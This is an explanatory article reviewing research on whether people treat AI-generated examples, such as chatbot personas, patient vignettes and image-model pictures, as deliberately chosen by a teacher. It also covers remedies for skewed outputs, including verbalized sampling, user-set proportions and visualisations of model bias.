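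Participants who saw random lines but believed a teacher had picked them gave the narrowest range. A user who assumes a model chose its similar examples carefully is in much the same position, and will also think the category is more uniform than it is. But every participant was told where the lines came from, so the experiment doesn't show what people assume when nobody tells them, as is usual with a chatbot.

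Even infants notice how somebody picks things. Shafto and colleagues describe a study by Xu and Denison (2009) in which infants watched a person take balls out of a bin. The infants were surprised to see the rarer balls come out when the person wore a blindfold, but much less surprised when the person could see into the bin and so could choose.

The rectangle game, in which teachers tended to click on the corners, also had learners, who saw points marked as inside or outside a hidden rectangle and drew the rectangle they thought was there. When both points were inside, learners who believed a teacher had picked them drew rectangles with the points near the corners. Learners who assumed the points were random should have drawn bigger rectangles, because two random points along a side are on average only a third of its length apart, or 10 cm on a 30 cm side.

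Ouyang and Frank say the game shows that learners do better with helpful points only if they know that somebody picked the points to help. The published experiment shows something narrower. Its comparison group chose their own points to ask about, so they saw different points from the others. The researchers also measured where the points fell in people's rectangles, not how accurate the rectangles were. The line experiment is better evidence because it varied what people heard about the examples independently of the examples themselves.

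In one version of the game, one point was inside the rectangle and the other outside. Learners who had earlier played the teacher placed the inside point near a corner, as the theory predicts, but those who hadn't tended not to, much like the comparison group. Knowing that a teacher picked the examples may not be enough if people haven't worked out how a teacher would pick them.

### A toy that squeaks

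In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) studied 85 preschoolers at a science museum. The researchers built a toy from coloured pipes that did four things a child wouldn't notice right away. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes hid a mirror.

An adult introduced the toy in one of four ways. In the first, a lesson, she said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak. In the second, she gave the same lesson but stopped right afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the third, she claimed to have just found the toy and seemed to make it squeak by accident. In the fourth, she only showed the toy. She then invited every child to play and try to figure out how it worked.

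| How the adult introduced the toy | Kinds of action the child tried | Share of playtime on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had the complete lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. They also stopped playing sooner, but that doesn't explain the result, because they had tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute.

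### The inference from omission

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as an inference from what the adult left out. If the toy had done anything else, a helpful adult who knew about it would have shown it. She didn't, so it probably does nothing else.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the other introductions should have a different effect. A child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy has a second function, and a 90% chance that a teacher who knew of one would show it. The chance of a lesson with only the squeak is then 0.1 if the toy has a second function and 1 if it doesn't, so after such a lesson the child should put the chance of a second function at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. An adult who makes the toy squeak by accident would show nothing else either way, so the chance stays at 50%. An adult who has to leave early might have been about to show something else, so the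 interrupted lesson is also weak evidence against a second function.

The strength of this inference depends on how likely the source was to show the missing thing if it existed. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot what kinds of fishermen there are, and it describes only old men in small boats. If the chatbot would leave out the crews of large trawlers 90% of the time even when they exist, their absence should lower her belief that they exist only from 50% to 47%. If she instead reasons as the child did about the adult, her belief falls to 9%.

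A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, makes it less likely that the children simply thought the adult wanted them to play with the squeaker. Some had the lesson themselves, while others watched the adult give it to another child or to their own parent. A fourth group overheard the adult making the toy squeak for her own enjoyment. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions after a direct lesson and 0.75 after watching the adult teach another child, but 1.31 after watching her teach their parent and 1.00 after overhearing her play.

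So a lesson for another child had nearly the same effect as a lesson for the child herself, although the adult wasn't asking the onlooker to do anything. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that a preschooler expects another child to know about as much as she does, and so to need the same lesson. A teacher could leave the light out of a lesson for an adult, who may already know about it. They concede that children may also have paid less attention when the pupil was their own parent. Each group had only 16 children, and the researchers measured how the children played instead of asking whether they thought the toy did anything else.

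In a more recent experiment, preschoolers explored a toy just as freely when an adult behaved like a teacher, provided she let them discover its use for themselves. This suggests that what an adult demonstrates matters more than whether she behaves like a teacher.

Users can unintentionally prevent the inference by how many examples they request. Someone who asks for one example of a fisherman has set the limit herself, so she can't infer anything from the absence of other kinds, however helpful the source. If she asks for six, a teacher could have used them to show several kinds, and if she doesn't specify a number, a teacher could have given as many as the subject needed.

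### What six similar examples suggest about a teacher

Human teachers usually vary their examples when they can give several, as did the students with the lines and the online workers who taught rules with strings of characters. Ouyang and Frank found that 102 of the workers' 130 groups of related strings started with one that fitted the rule. These teachers began with a clear member of the category and then showed where the category ended.

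These experiments provide little evidence about how a teacher chooses a single example. Some trials of the rectangle game allowed only one point, but Shafto and colleagues concentrated on the trials with two. A prototype would be a sensible choice for a single example, so a good teacher could describe one old fisherman with a pipe, but probably wouldn't give six examples that were all like him.

Someone who sees six similar examples might therefore reasonably doubt that a teacher picked them. If the viewer of the six bearded fishermen were certain that a teacher had matched the pictures to the true share of bearded men, she would raise her estimate of that share to 94%. Suppose she instead thinks it equally likely that the source always shows the most common kind of man. A teacher would show six bearded men only if more than eleven-twelfths of the men had beards, and she gave that a 2% chance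 before seeing the pictures. The other source would show six if most men had beards, which she gave a 50% chance. Six beards are therefore about 25 times as likely from the other source, and her estimate should be 70%, barely above the 69% she would reach if she ruled out a teacher.

So a reader draws extreme conclusions from repetitive examples only if she is very confident that a teacher chose them, or if she doesn't notice that a teacher would have chosen differently. The participants who saw random lines and believed a teacher had chosen them had little chance to notice this, because they saw only three lines.

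### Robots and tutors

In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank link what people learn from one another to how they reason about the people involved, because the learner sees the results of somebody's actions. On this account, how far this applies to machines depends on whether people treat a machine's output as something it did for a reason.

Children can learn from a robot about as well as from a person. *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children* randomly assigned 62 children to a robot or a human demonstrator. The children named parts of the body, copied movements and recognised emotions from postures. The type of demonstrator made no significant overall difference on most tasks, though age mattered more for copying sequences of movements when the demonstrator was human. With about 31 children in each group, the study could have missed a small or moderate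 difference. It also measured whether children learned what the robot showed them, which they could do without considering why the robot showed it or what it left out.

Another experiment gives a reason to think that people infer less from a robot's examples than from a person's. Manzi et al. (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, showed 58 Italian children aged 3 to 5 videos in which a person and a robot each looked at one of two objects. The children took the person's gaze as a sign of which object the person preferred, but not the robot's. If a child doesn't think a robot looks at a ball because it likes the ball, she may also not think it demonstrates a toy's squeak because the toy does nothing else. Gaze is a weak clue to intention, though, and people may respond quite differently to a chatbot that explains its choices in words.

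*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' attitudes to tutors they thought were human or AI. Each student had text chats with a "Human Tutor" and an "AI Tutor", in random order, but one experienced teacher played both. The teacher followed the same loose script each time, and the researchers compared the number and length of the messages to check whether the teacher behaved differently in the two roles.

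A person types more slowly than an AI, so the researchers told students that they had slowed the AI down to give students more time to reflect. This explanation would make sense to students, but it also suggests that somebody designed the tutor's behaviour for their benefit. In a test of the teacher assumption, it could encourage the belief that researchers want to measure.

Researchers could also test for the teacher assumption without describing the source, by changing who decides the number of examples. One group of users would ask for six fishermen and get six bearded ones. Another would ask for as many as it takes to show what fishermen are like, and the chatbot would describe one bearded man and stop. Six examples should change users' beliefs more than one if users treat them as random draws, or if beliefs change because bearded men come to mind easily. If users think of the chatbot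 as a teacher, the single example could have at least as much effect as the six, because a teacher who stops after one fisherman seems to think the others are like him.

### Examples that an algorithm chose to be helpful

A program can follow the formula for a teacher even if nobody thinks of it as one. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used such a program to help people predict how an image classifier labels photographs. Participants saw a photograph and guessed which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", the classifier had given it. Some also saw four example photographs, two from each category.

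*Bayesian teaching* means choosing examples by how likely they are to lead a simulated learner to the intended answer. For each photograph, the program calculated the probability that a set of four examples would make the simulated learner agree with the classifier. Sets with a high probability counted as helpful, and those with a low probability as misleading.

In a separate study, participants chose between a helpful set of examples and either a random or a misleading one. They slightly but reliably preferred helpful sets to random ones, and they preferred them much more strongly to misleading ones. The preference for helpful examples was greatest when the categories were unfamiliar. Hardly anyone needs help recognizing a barn, but someone who can't tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier needs good pictures of both.

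This shows that people can recognise helpful examples when they compare two sets, but not that they assume a single set is helpful and draw stronger conclusions from it for that reason. A person might choose the clearer terrier pictures and still treat them as if they had been picked at random. Testing whether people make that assumption would take an experiment like the one with the lines.

The simulated learner does not assume that a teacher chose the examples. It treats each pair of examples as a sample from a category and computes which category the new photograph fits better. Helpful examples improved people's predictions compared with random ones, but only when the classifier was right. Because the program selected the examples for a learner that does not account for how they were chosen, people could have improved without thinking about the selection either.

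In this study, "helpful" also had the unusual meaning of useful for predicting the classifier's answers, including its mistakes. There were twice as many mistakes as correct answers. If the classifier had labelled a barn as a flagpole, the most helpful photographs were the ones that made the barn look more like the flagpoles. Such a set could give a poor idea of ordinary barns.

Participants who got no examples or other explanation predicted 85% of the classifier's correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. They seem to have expected it to classify images as they would. With a full explanation, which included helpful examples and maps of the parts of each image that mattered to the classifier, participants predicted 79% of its correct answers and 44% of its mistakes. So people may assume by default that a machine will be right, at least when the task is easy for them.

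### Why a chatbot might seem like a teacher

Two researchers argued in *Science* in 2023 that generative AI could distort people's beliefs more than other sources do. People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable, and even young children learn better from someone who claims to know the subject. People show doubt when they speak by hesitating, correcting themselves or saying "I think", whereas models produce fluent answers without these signs. People also readily see intentions where there are none, even in simple shapes moving on a screen.

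The same researchers point out that people tend to ask a chatbot when they are unsure, and therefore most open to persuasion. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and give later evidence less weight. A faulty belief could then be hard to correct, and many users of the same system could acquire it and pass it on.

These points support only part of the teacher assumption, because a source can know a subject without choosing its examples to help anyone. Someone might think that a chatbot knows everything ever written about fishing and never wonder why it described this particular fisherman. The loss of curiosity resembles what happened to the children with the toy, but it doesn't require a teacher, since people may stop looking once they think their question is settled. The *Science* article draws mainly on earlier psychology, not on experiments in which people used generative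 AI.

Chatbots can also write "I think", but they have little reason to when they give an example. Describing a fisherman as an old man with a pipe isn't a claim about how many fishermen are old, so the chatbot has nothing to qualify, though it could add that he may not be typical.

An answer adapted to the user is more like a teacher's. If a chatbot explains that it made the fisherman cheerful because the story is for five-year-olds, the author can reasonably think it chose him with her in mind. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) distinguishes talking with an AI partner from learning from things AI has made, such as a picture. It warns that a program that imitates a human presence, and not just human explanations, can take on roles such as mentor or intellectual authority. If so, people should be more likely to read examples as a teacher's in a long tutoring chat than when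 they look at six pictures in a survey.

### Why it might not

A user may instead think of a chatbot as a search tool. She would then take the fisherman as something it found, like the first result of a web search. If she thinks such results are a fair sample of fishermen, six bearded men should raise her estimate to 80%, the figure for random draws. If she thinks they only reflect what people like to write about, her estimate should rise less.

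People who distrust a chatbot are also less likely to read its examples as a teacher's, though they may not know which way to adjust. Studies of AI labels have had mixed results so far. Labelling a judgement about sad and happy faces as AI-made made people more likely to follow it, but labels had no significant effect in the picture studies, which compared AI with an artist rather than a teacher.

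Assuming that someone is teaching can lead to worse conclusions even when they are. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) studied this with the roles reversed, with a robot learning its objective from a human. The people were trying to teach, and a model of their teaching predicted their behaviour fairly well. Even so, a robot that assumed they were teaching did worse than one that took their behaviour literally. A model that better predicted people's behaviour did not necessarily help the robot learn the objective. Conclusions drawn from a teacher's choices depend on exactly how the teacher chooses, so small errors in modelling this can matter. Users know even less about how a language model chooses its examples than the robot's designers knew about how people teach.

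### Where the assumption would matter

Most of the belief changes described so far could happen even if people don't read the examples as a teacher's. The random-draw assumption or ease of recall could explain the results with pictures, and the prison guard experiment is evidence against the teacher explanation. The small rise in confidence in the number game fits several explanations. Someone who believes Dr Elena Vasquez exists after finding her on three websites only has to assume that the websites are honest.

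Example patients are the most natural place to look for the assumption, because the student is trying to learn and may have asked the chatbot to teach her. The assumption's effect would depend on what she thinks the chatbot is teaching. If she thinks it is showing her who usually has heart failure, five male patients are strong evidence that most are men. If she thinks it has picked cases that are easy to recognise, she should conclude much less about how many patients are men. But she may then wonder why a teacher would make every patient a man, and decide that sex is an important clue to the diagnosis. That would be another mistake with hypertension, which is about equally common in men and women, and she wouldn't make it if she thought the patients were random.

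The assumption could matter even more for personas, because designers use them to decide which kinds of customer to plan for. Suppose a company asks a model for five customers of its tide app and gets five old men who fish alone. If the designers treat them as random draws, they should still allow for other kinds of customer, because even if a fifth of the customers were young crew members on trawlers, a random five would include none 33% of the time. Designers who believe that the model knows their market and has covered every important group would rule out trawler crews, and might never test the app on a crowded deck.

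## Asking a model for varied examples or for the distribution

If a designer asks a model for five customers and gets five old men who fish alone, the designer could ask for five who differ, or ask what share of customers are young. Developers could change the model so that it varies its examples without being asked, or tell users how it picks them. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, but mostly by measuring the examples. Those measurements don't show whether people's beliefs become more accurate, and more variety can make beliefs less accurate.

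### Several answers with probabilities

In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, provide a prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot. The prompt requests five responses with their probabilities and instructs the model to sample them at random from the full distribution.

The method follows from their account of mode collapse. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give its most typical joke. If it is asked for a distribution of jokes, its most typical answer is itself a distribution, which they argue should resemble the variety of the base model's jokes.

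Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in poems, stories and jokes as asking for one answer at a time. In the test that followed one model through post-training, verbalized sampling kept the variety of poems at about 30%, compared with 10.8% for single requests and 45.4% for the base model. Larger models benefited more. The simplest version of the method lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

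People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave most of the improvement, so the probabilities added little. For stories, the plain list made almost no difference.

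*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. It measured the share of possible answers to simple questions that a model could produce. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities, and a request that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2%. In a second prompt format, the request with probabilities did slightly better, at 77.6% compared with 76.3%. For tasks like this, asking for many answers at once may matter more than asking for their probabilities.

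More variety doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. But people write about a state for many reasons besides its population. If medical writing overstates the share of heart disease patients who are men, a model that exactly matched the variety in its training text would still describe too many men.

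One of their tests did compare models with people. The models played the participants in an experiment on charitable giving and decided how much to donate. With verbalized sampling, the spread of their donations was closer to that of the real participants.

Another version of the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below 10%. This increases variety by leaving out typical cases, so a user who mistook five fishermen generated this way for a random sample would overestimate how common unusual fishermen are.

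Verbalized sampling has been shown to change outputs, but its effect on users' beliefs is unknown. The raters judged how different two stories were and did not judge how common anything in them was.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

The prompt tells the model to sample at random, which Jang and colleagues found models do poorly. They tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one answer at a time so that its answers, taken together, would match given proportions. These included telling it how skewed its earlier answers had been, showing it 20 examples in the right proportions, and having it pick a random number and look up the matching answer. The last method failed partly because the model's numbers weren't random.

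The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's answers to match the target. With two options, this equals the size of the skew. Averaged over five targets, the error was at least 43% for all eight methods. Asking for a list of 20 answers in the target proportions, or for the probabilities themselves, gave an error of 3%.

Raising the temperature wouldn't have helped either. Getting GPT-4o to give A 70% of the time would have taken a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's limit is 2.

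These results help to explain why verbalized sampling works even though models sample badly. The model writes its answers in one reply, where it can balance each against the others instead of drawing them independently. GPT-4o put the 20 answers in almost the same order in every list, so anyone who used only the first answer from each list would keep getting the same one. The error was smaller for longer lists, falling from 30% to 60% for lists of one to no more than 5% for lists of ten.

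The pattern held for five other models, though to different degrees. When asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave 47, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, most often 73 (11% of the time). All five models matched every target to within 5% when writing lists.

In these tests, the prompt gave the right proportions. A model can get the proportions wrong when it has to supply them itself. On 100 questions from American opinion polls, GPT-4o's descriptions of the public's answers were off by an average of 22%. Its error was 46% when it answered each question as 100 different personas. Verbalized sampling did about as well as plain description, with an error of 23%.

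Someone who needs separate answers can vary the wording. When Jang and colleagues randomly rephrased the poll questions and reordered the options, the error for personas fell from 46% to 36%. Changing only the spacing and punctuation hardly helped.

### Three ways to request patients with heart failure

None of these studies tested the methods on patient cases, so the table below is hypothetical. It assumes a model like GPT-4, which made 90% of its heart-failure patients men, although about half of real patients are men. As in the earlier example, the student starts with a weak belief centred on an even split and treats the patients as random draws.

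| What she asks for | Patients she might get | Her estimate of the share who are men |
|---|---|---|
| One patient | One man | 60% |
| One patient in each of ten chats | Nine men and one woman | 79% |
| Ten patients in one reply | Five men and five women | 50% |
| The percentage of patients who are men, then ten patients to match (the model says 50%) | Five men and five women | 50% |
| The same, but the model wrongly says 70% | Seven men and three women | 64% |

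The third row is a guess based on the theory behind verbalized sampling, in which a plain list spreads evenly over related cases. A list split evenly between men and women would be about right for heart failure. For a disease in which 90% of patients are women, it would understate the share of women by 40 percentage points.

Asking for the percentage first gives the student a number she can check against a published source, though the number may be wrong. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common a disease was in each group made little difference in the earlier vignette study, but GPT-4 was still writing one patient at a time.

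If a group makes up 3% of patients, a representative set of ten would normally include nobody from it, and the student might conclude that these people don't get the disease. She would avoid this mistake if she also saw the percentages. Matching each feature separately can also create false combinations. If half of patients are women and half are over 75, a set in which all the women and none of the men are over 75 would match both figures, even if many male patients are over 75.

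A student who wants only one patient can make the random choice herself. If half of patients are men, she can toss a coin to decide whether to ask for a man or a woman. She shouldn't ask the model to toss it, because GPT-4o answered heads 85% of the time.

### Setting the proportions for the user

Most people won't write careful prompts, so some remedies change the system instead. The researchers who ran the six-picture experiments also developed SDXL-Inc, a version of SDXL that lets users set the proportions of race and gender. A user who asks the original model for six accountants has a 56% chance of seeing only men. Setting the share of men to 50% would reduce that chance to under 2%.

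Varied pictures from the researchers' altered models also lowered viewers' estimates. This is evidence that the remedy changes both outputs and beliefs, though the example of the White chefs showed that the changes are not always for the better.

A developer can also rewrite the user's request before it reaches the image model. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three image generators and 100 requests, such as "a photo of a French person". GPT-4o scored the pictures for stereotypes using a set of questions. A language model then rewrote the requests to ask for more diversity and realistic context. Average stereotype scores fell by 61% for nationalities, 69% for occupations and 51% for adjectives such as "smart".

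The same questions guided both the rewriting and the scoring, so the method may look better on this score than it would on an independent one. A lower score doesn't mean that the pictures are closer to the base rates. Some of the new pictures were more generic and fitted the request less well. Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people, and the stereotyped pictures often seemed closer to what they expected. The interviews give some idea of what people picture when they read a request, but they don't show whether the new pictures changed anyone's beliefs.

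### Which proportions to aim for

A user who can set the proportions has to decide what they should be. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) describes three standards that researchers have used or discussed: real proportions, equal shares, and deliberate over-representation of a group that is usually in the minority.

These standards can have very different effects on beliefs. Suppose a viewer thinks that 20% of CEOs are women, as firmly as if she had met ten CEOs, two of them women. She then sees ten pictures of CEOs and treats them as a random sample.

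| Standard | Women in the ten pictures | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real share among the heads of the 500 largest US companies (about 10%) | 1 | 15% |
| Real share among all US chief executives (27% in the earlier image-search study) | 3 | 25% |
| Equal shares | 5 | 35% |
| Only women | 10 | 60% |

Even someone who wants examples to match real proportions must first decide what counts as a CEO, because 10% women is about right for the largest companies but too low for chief executives in general.

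Real proportions suit a picture meant to inform. They are less obviously right for a careers poster, which might show equal numbers of men and women to suggest that the job is open to both. Such a poster misleads people about frequency only if they treat it as a sample. Some researchers argue that temporarily over-representing a group could draw attention to discrimination. A company planning an app may also want a persona from every important group of customers, including small ones, as long as nobody uses the set to estimate the size of each group.

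Richter and colleagues first asked 719 Americans to estimate how many people out of ten were men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners (apparently meaning kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists. Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people have depression, helped disguise the purpose. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of one of the six groups. Each picture showed ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and participants chose the mix they found appropriate.

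Participants' choices were mostly close to their own estimates. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average choice didn't differ significantly from the average estimate. For the other three groups, it was somewhat nearer to an even split. For example, participants thought 80% of CEOs were men and wanted about 66% of the CEOs in the pictures to be men. Results were similar for men and women, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes.

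Only 5% of participants wanted equal numbers when they thought the real numbers were unequal, and 12% wanted the minority gender to be in the majority. Another 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated. That 26% probably understates how many were trying to match reality, because participants may have forgotten which of their 15 estimates applied.

A further 14% chose a picture with only the typical gender, such as ten male firefighters, although they had estimated that some firefighters were women. Richter and colleagues suggest that these people wanted paradigmatic examples, which would mean they were asking for prototypes. Some might instead have misremembered their own estimate of nine out of ten.

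The study's title refers to "real" proportions, but participants matched the pictures to their own beliefs, and nobody told them the true figures. After adjusting for the kind of group, someone whose estimate of the share of men was 10 points higher wanted about 4.5 points more men in the pictures. If skewed pictures raised people's estimates, users might then want more skewed pictures, and a company that followed their preferences would help to keep the error going.

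The study covered only gender, and its participants judged groups of ten, whereas many users ask for a picture of one person.

### Variety that misinformed

Adding variety can also create skew. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. When users asked for German soldiers from the Second World War, it drew people from a range of ethnic groups, including indigenous people in German uniforms. Richter and colleagues attribute this to a policy of over-representing women and minorities.

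Nearly all German soldiers in that war were white, so a representative set of six pictures would probably have shown six white men. Varying the people shown, which would improve a model's pictures of accountants, made these pictures less accurate. A single rule about variety can't work for every request, because some categories are uniform.

The pictures gave false information, but the episode doesn't show how many people believed it. Many adults would have recognised the mistake immediately. A child learning about the war might not have, and most people would find a similar mistake harder to spot in pictures of a less familiar army.

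### Explaining how the examples arose

Another approach is to keep the examples and tell people about their source. The experiment with coloured balls suggests that the explanation has to be precise. A label might replace "made by AI" with a statement that the model draws men in 91% of its pictures of accountants, whatever the real share. A viewer would also need the real figure, and the carjacking experiment showed that she might not use it even then.

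In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) tested two ways of showing people a model's skew. They had SDXL produce many pictures for each of 40 descriptions, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". For each description, their program discarded faces that were turned or tilted too far, lined up the eyes in the rest, and took the median colour at each point to make one blended portrait.

They then showed 291 Americans either the 40 portraits or a table giving the gender and skin tone of the people in them. Participants rated whether the model made broader groups, such as white-collar workers and criminals, look more male or female and lighter- or darker-skinned. Both formats revealed large skews, and participants were about equally confident in their ratings whichever format they saw. They spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 seconds on the table.

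On a five-point scale, average trust in AI outputs fell from 3.6 to 3.1, and belief that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.4 to 2.6. Neither drop differed significantly between the formats. Every participant saw evidence of skew, so the study can't show how much of the change came from answering similar questions twice in a survey about bias.

Republicans who saw the portraits found the skew more worrying than Republicans who saw the table. Ding and colleagues suggest that portraits might reach people who are otherwise less concerned about AI bias. However, this was one of two significant results in 114 tests of whether the effect of the format differed between groups of viewers, and chance alone would produce about one at the threshold they used.

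Blended portraits also hide how varied the original pictures are. If 60% of the pictures show men, the blend could look much the same as if 95% did. The researchers' software classified only six of the 40 portraits as women, but that doesn't mean only 15% of the original pictures showed women. A blended portrait gives viewers a single face to associate with "a felon", much as a prototype does. Ding and colleagues warn that portraits shown without an explanation could reinforce the stereotypes they are meant to expose.

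The study shows that people can learn about a model's skew from either format and trust AI less afterwards. It didn't measure participants' beliefs about what share of real doctors are women or how dark-skinned real felons are, so it can't show whether people who understand the skew are less likely to take the model's examples as typical.
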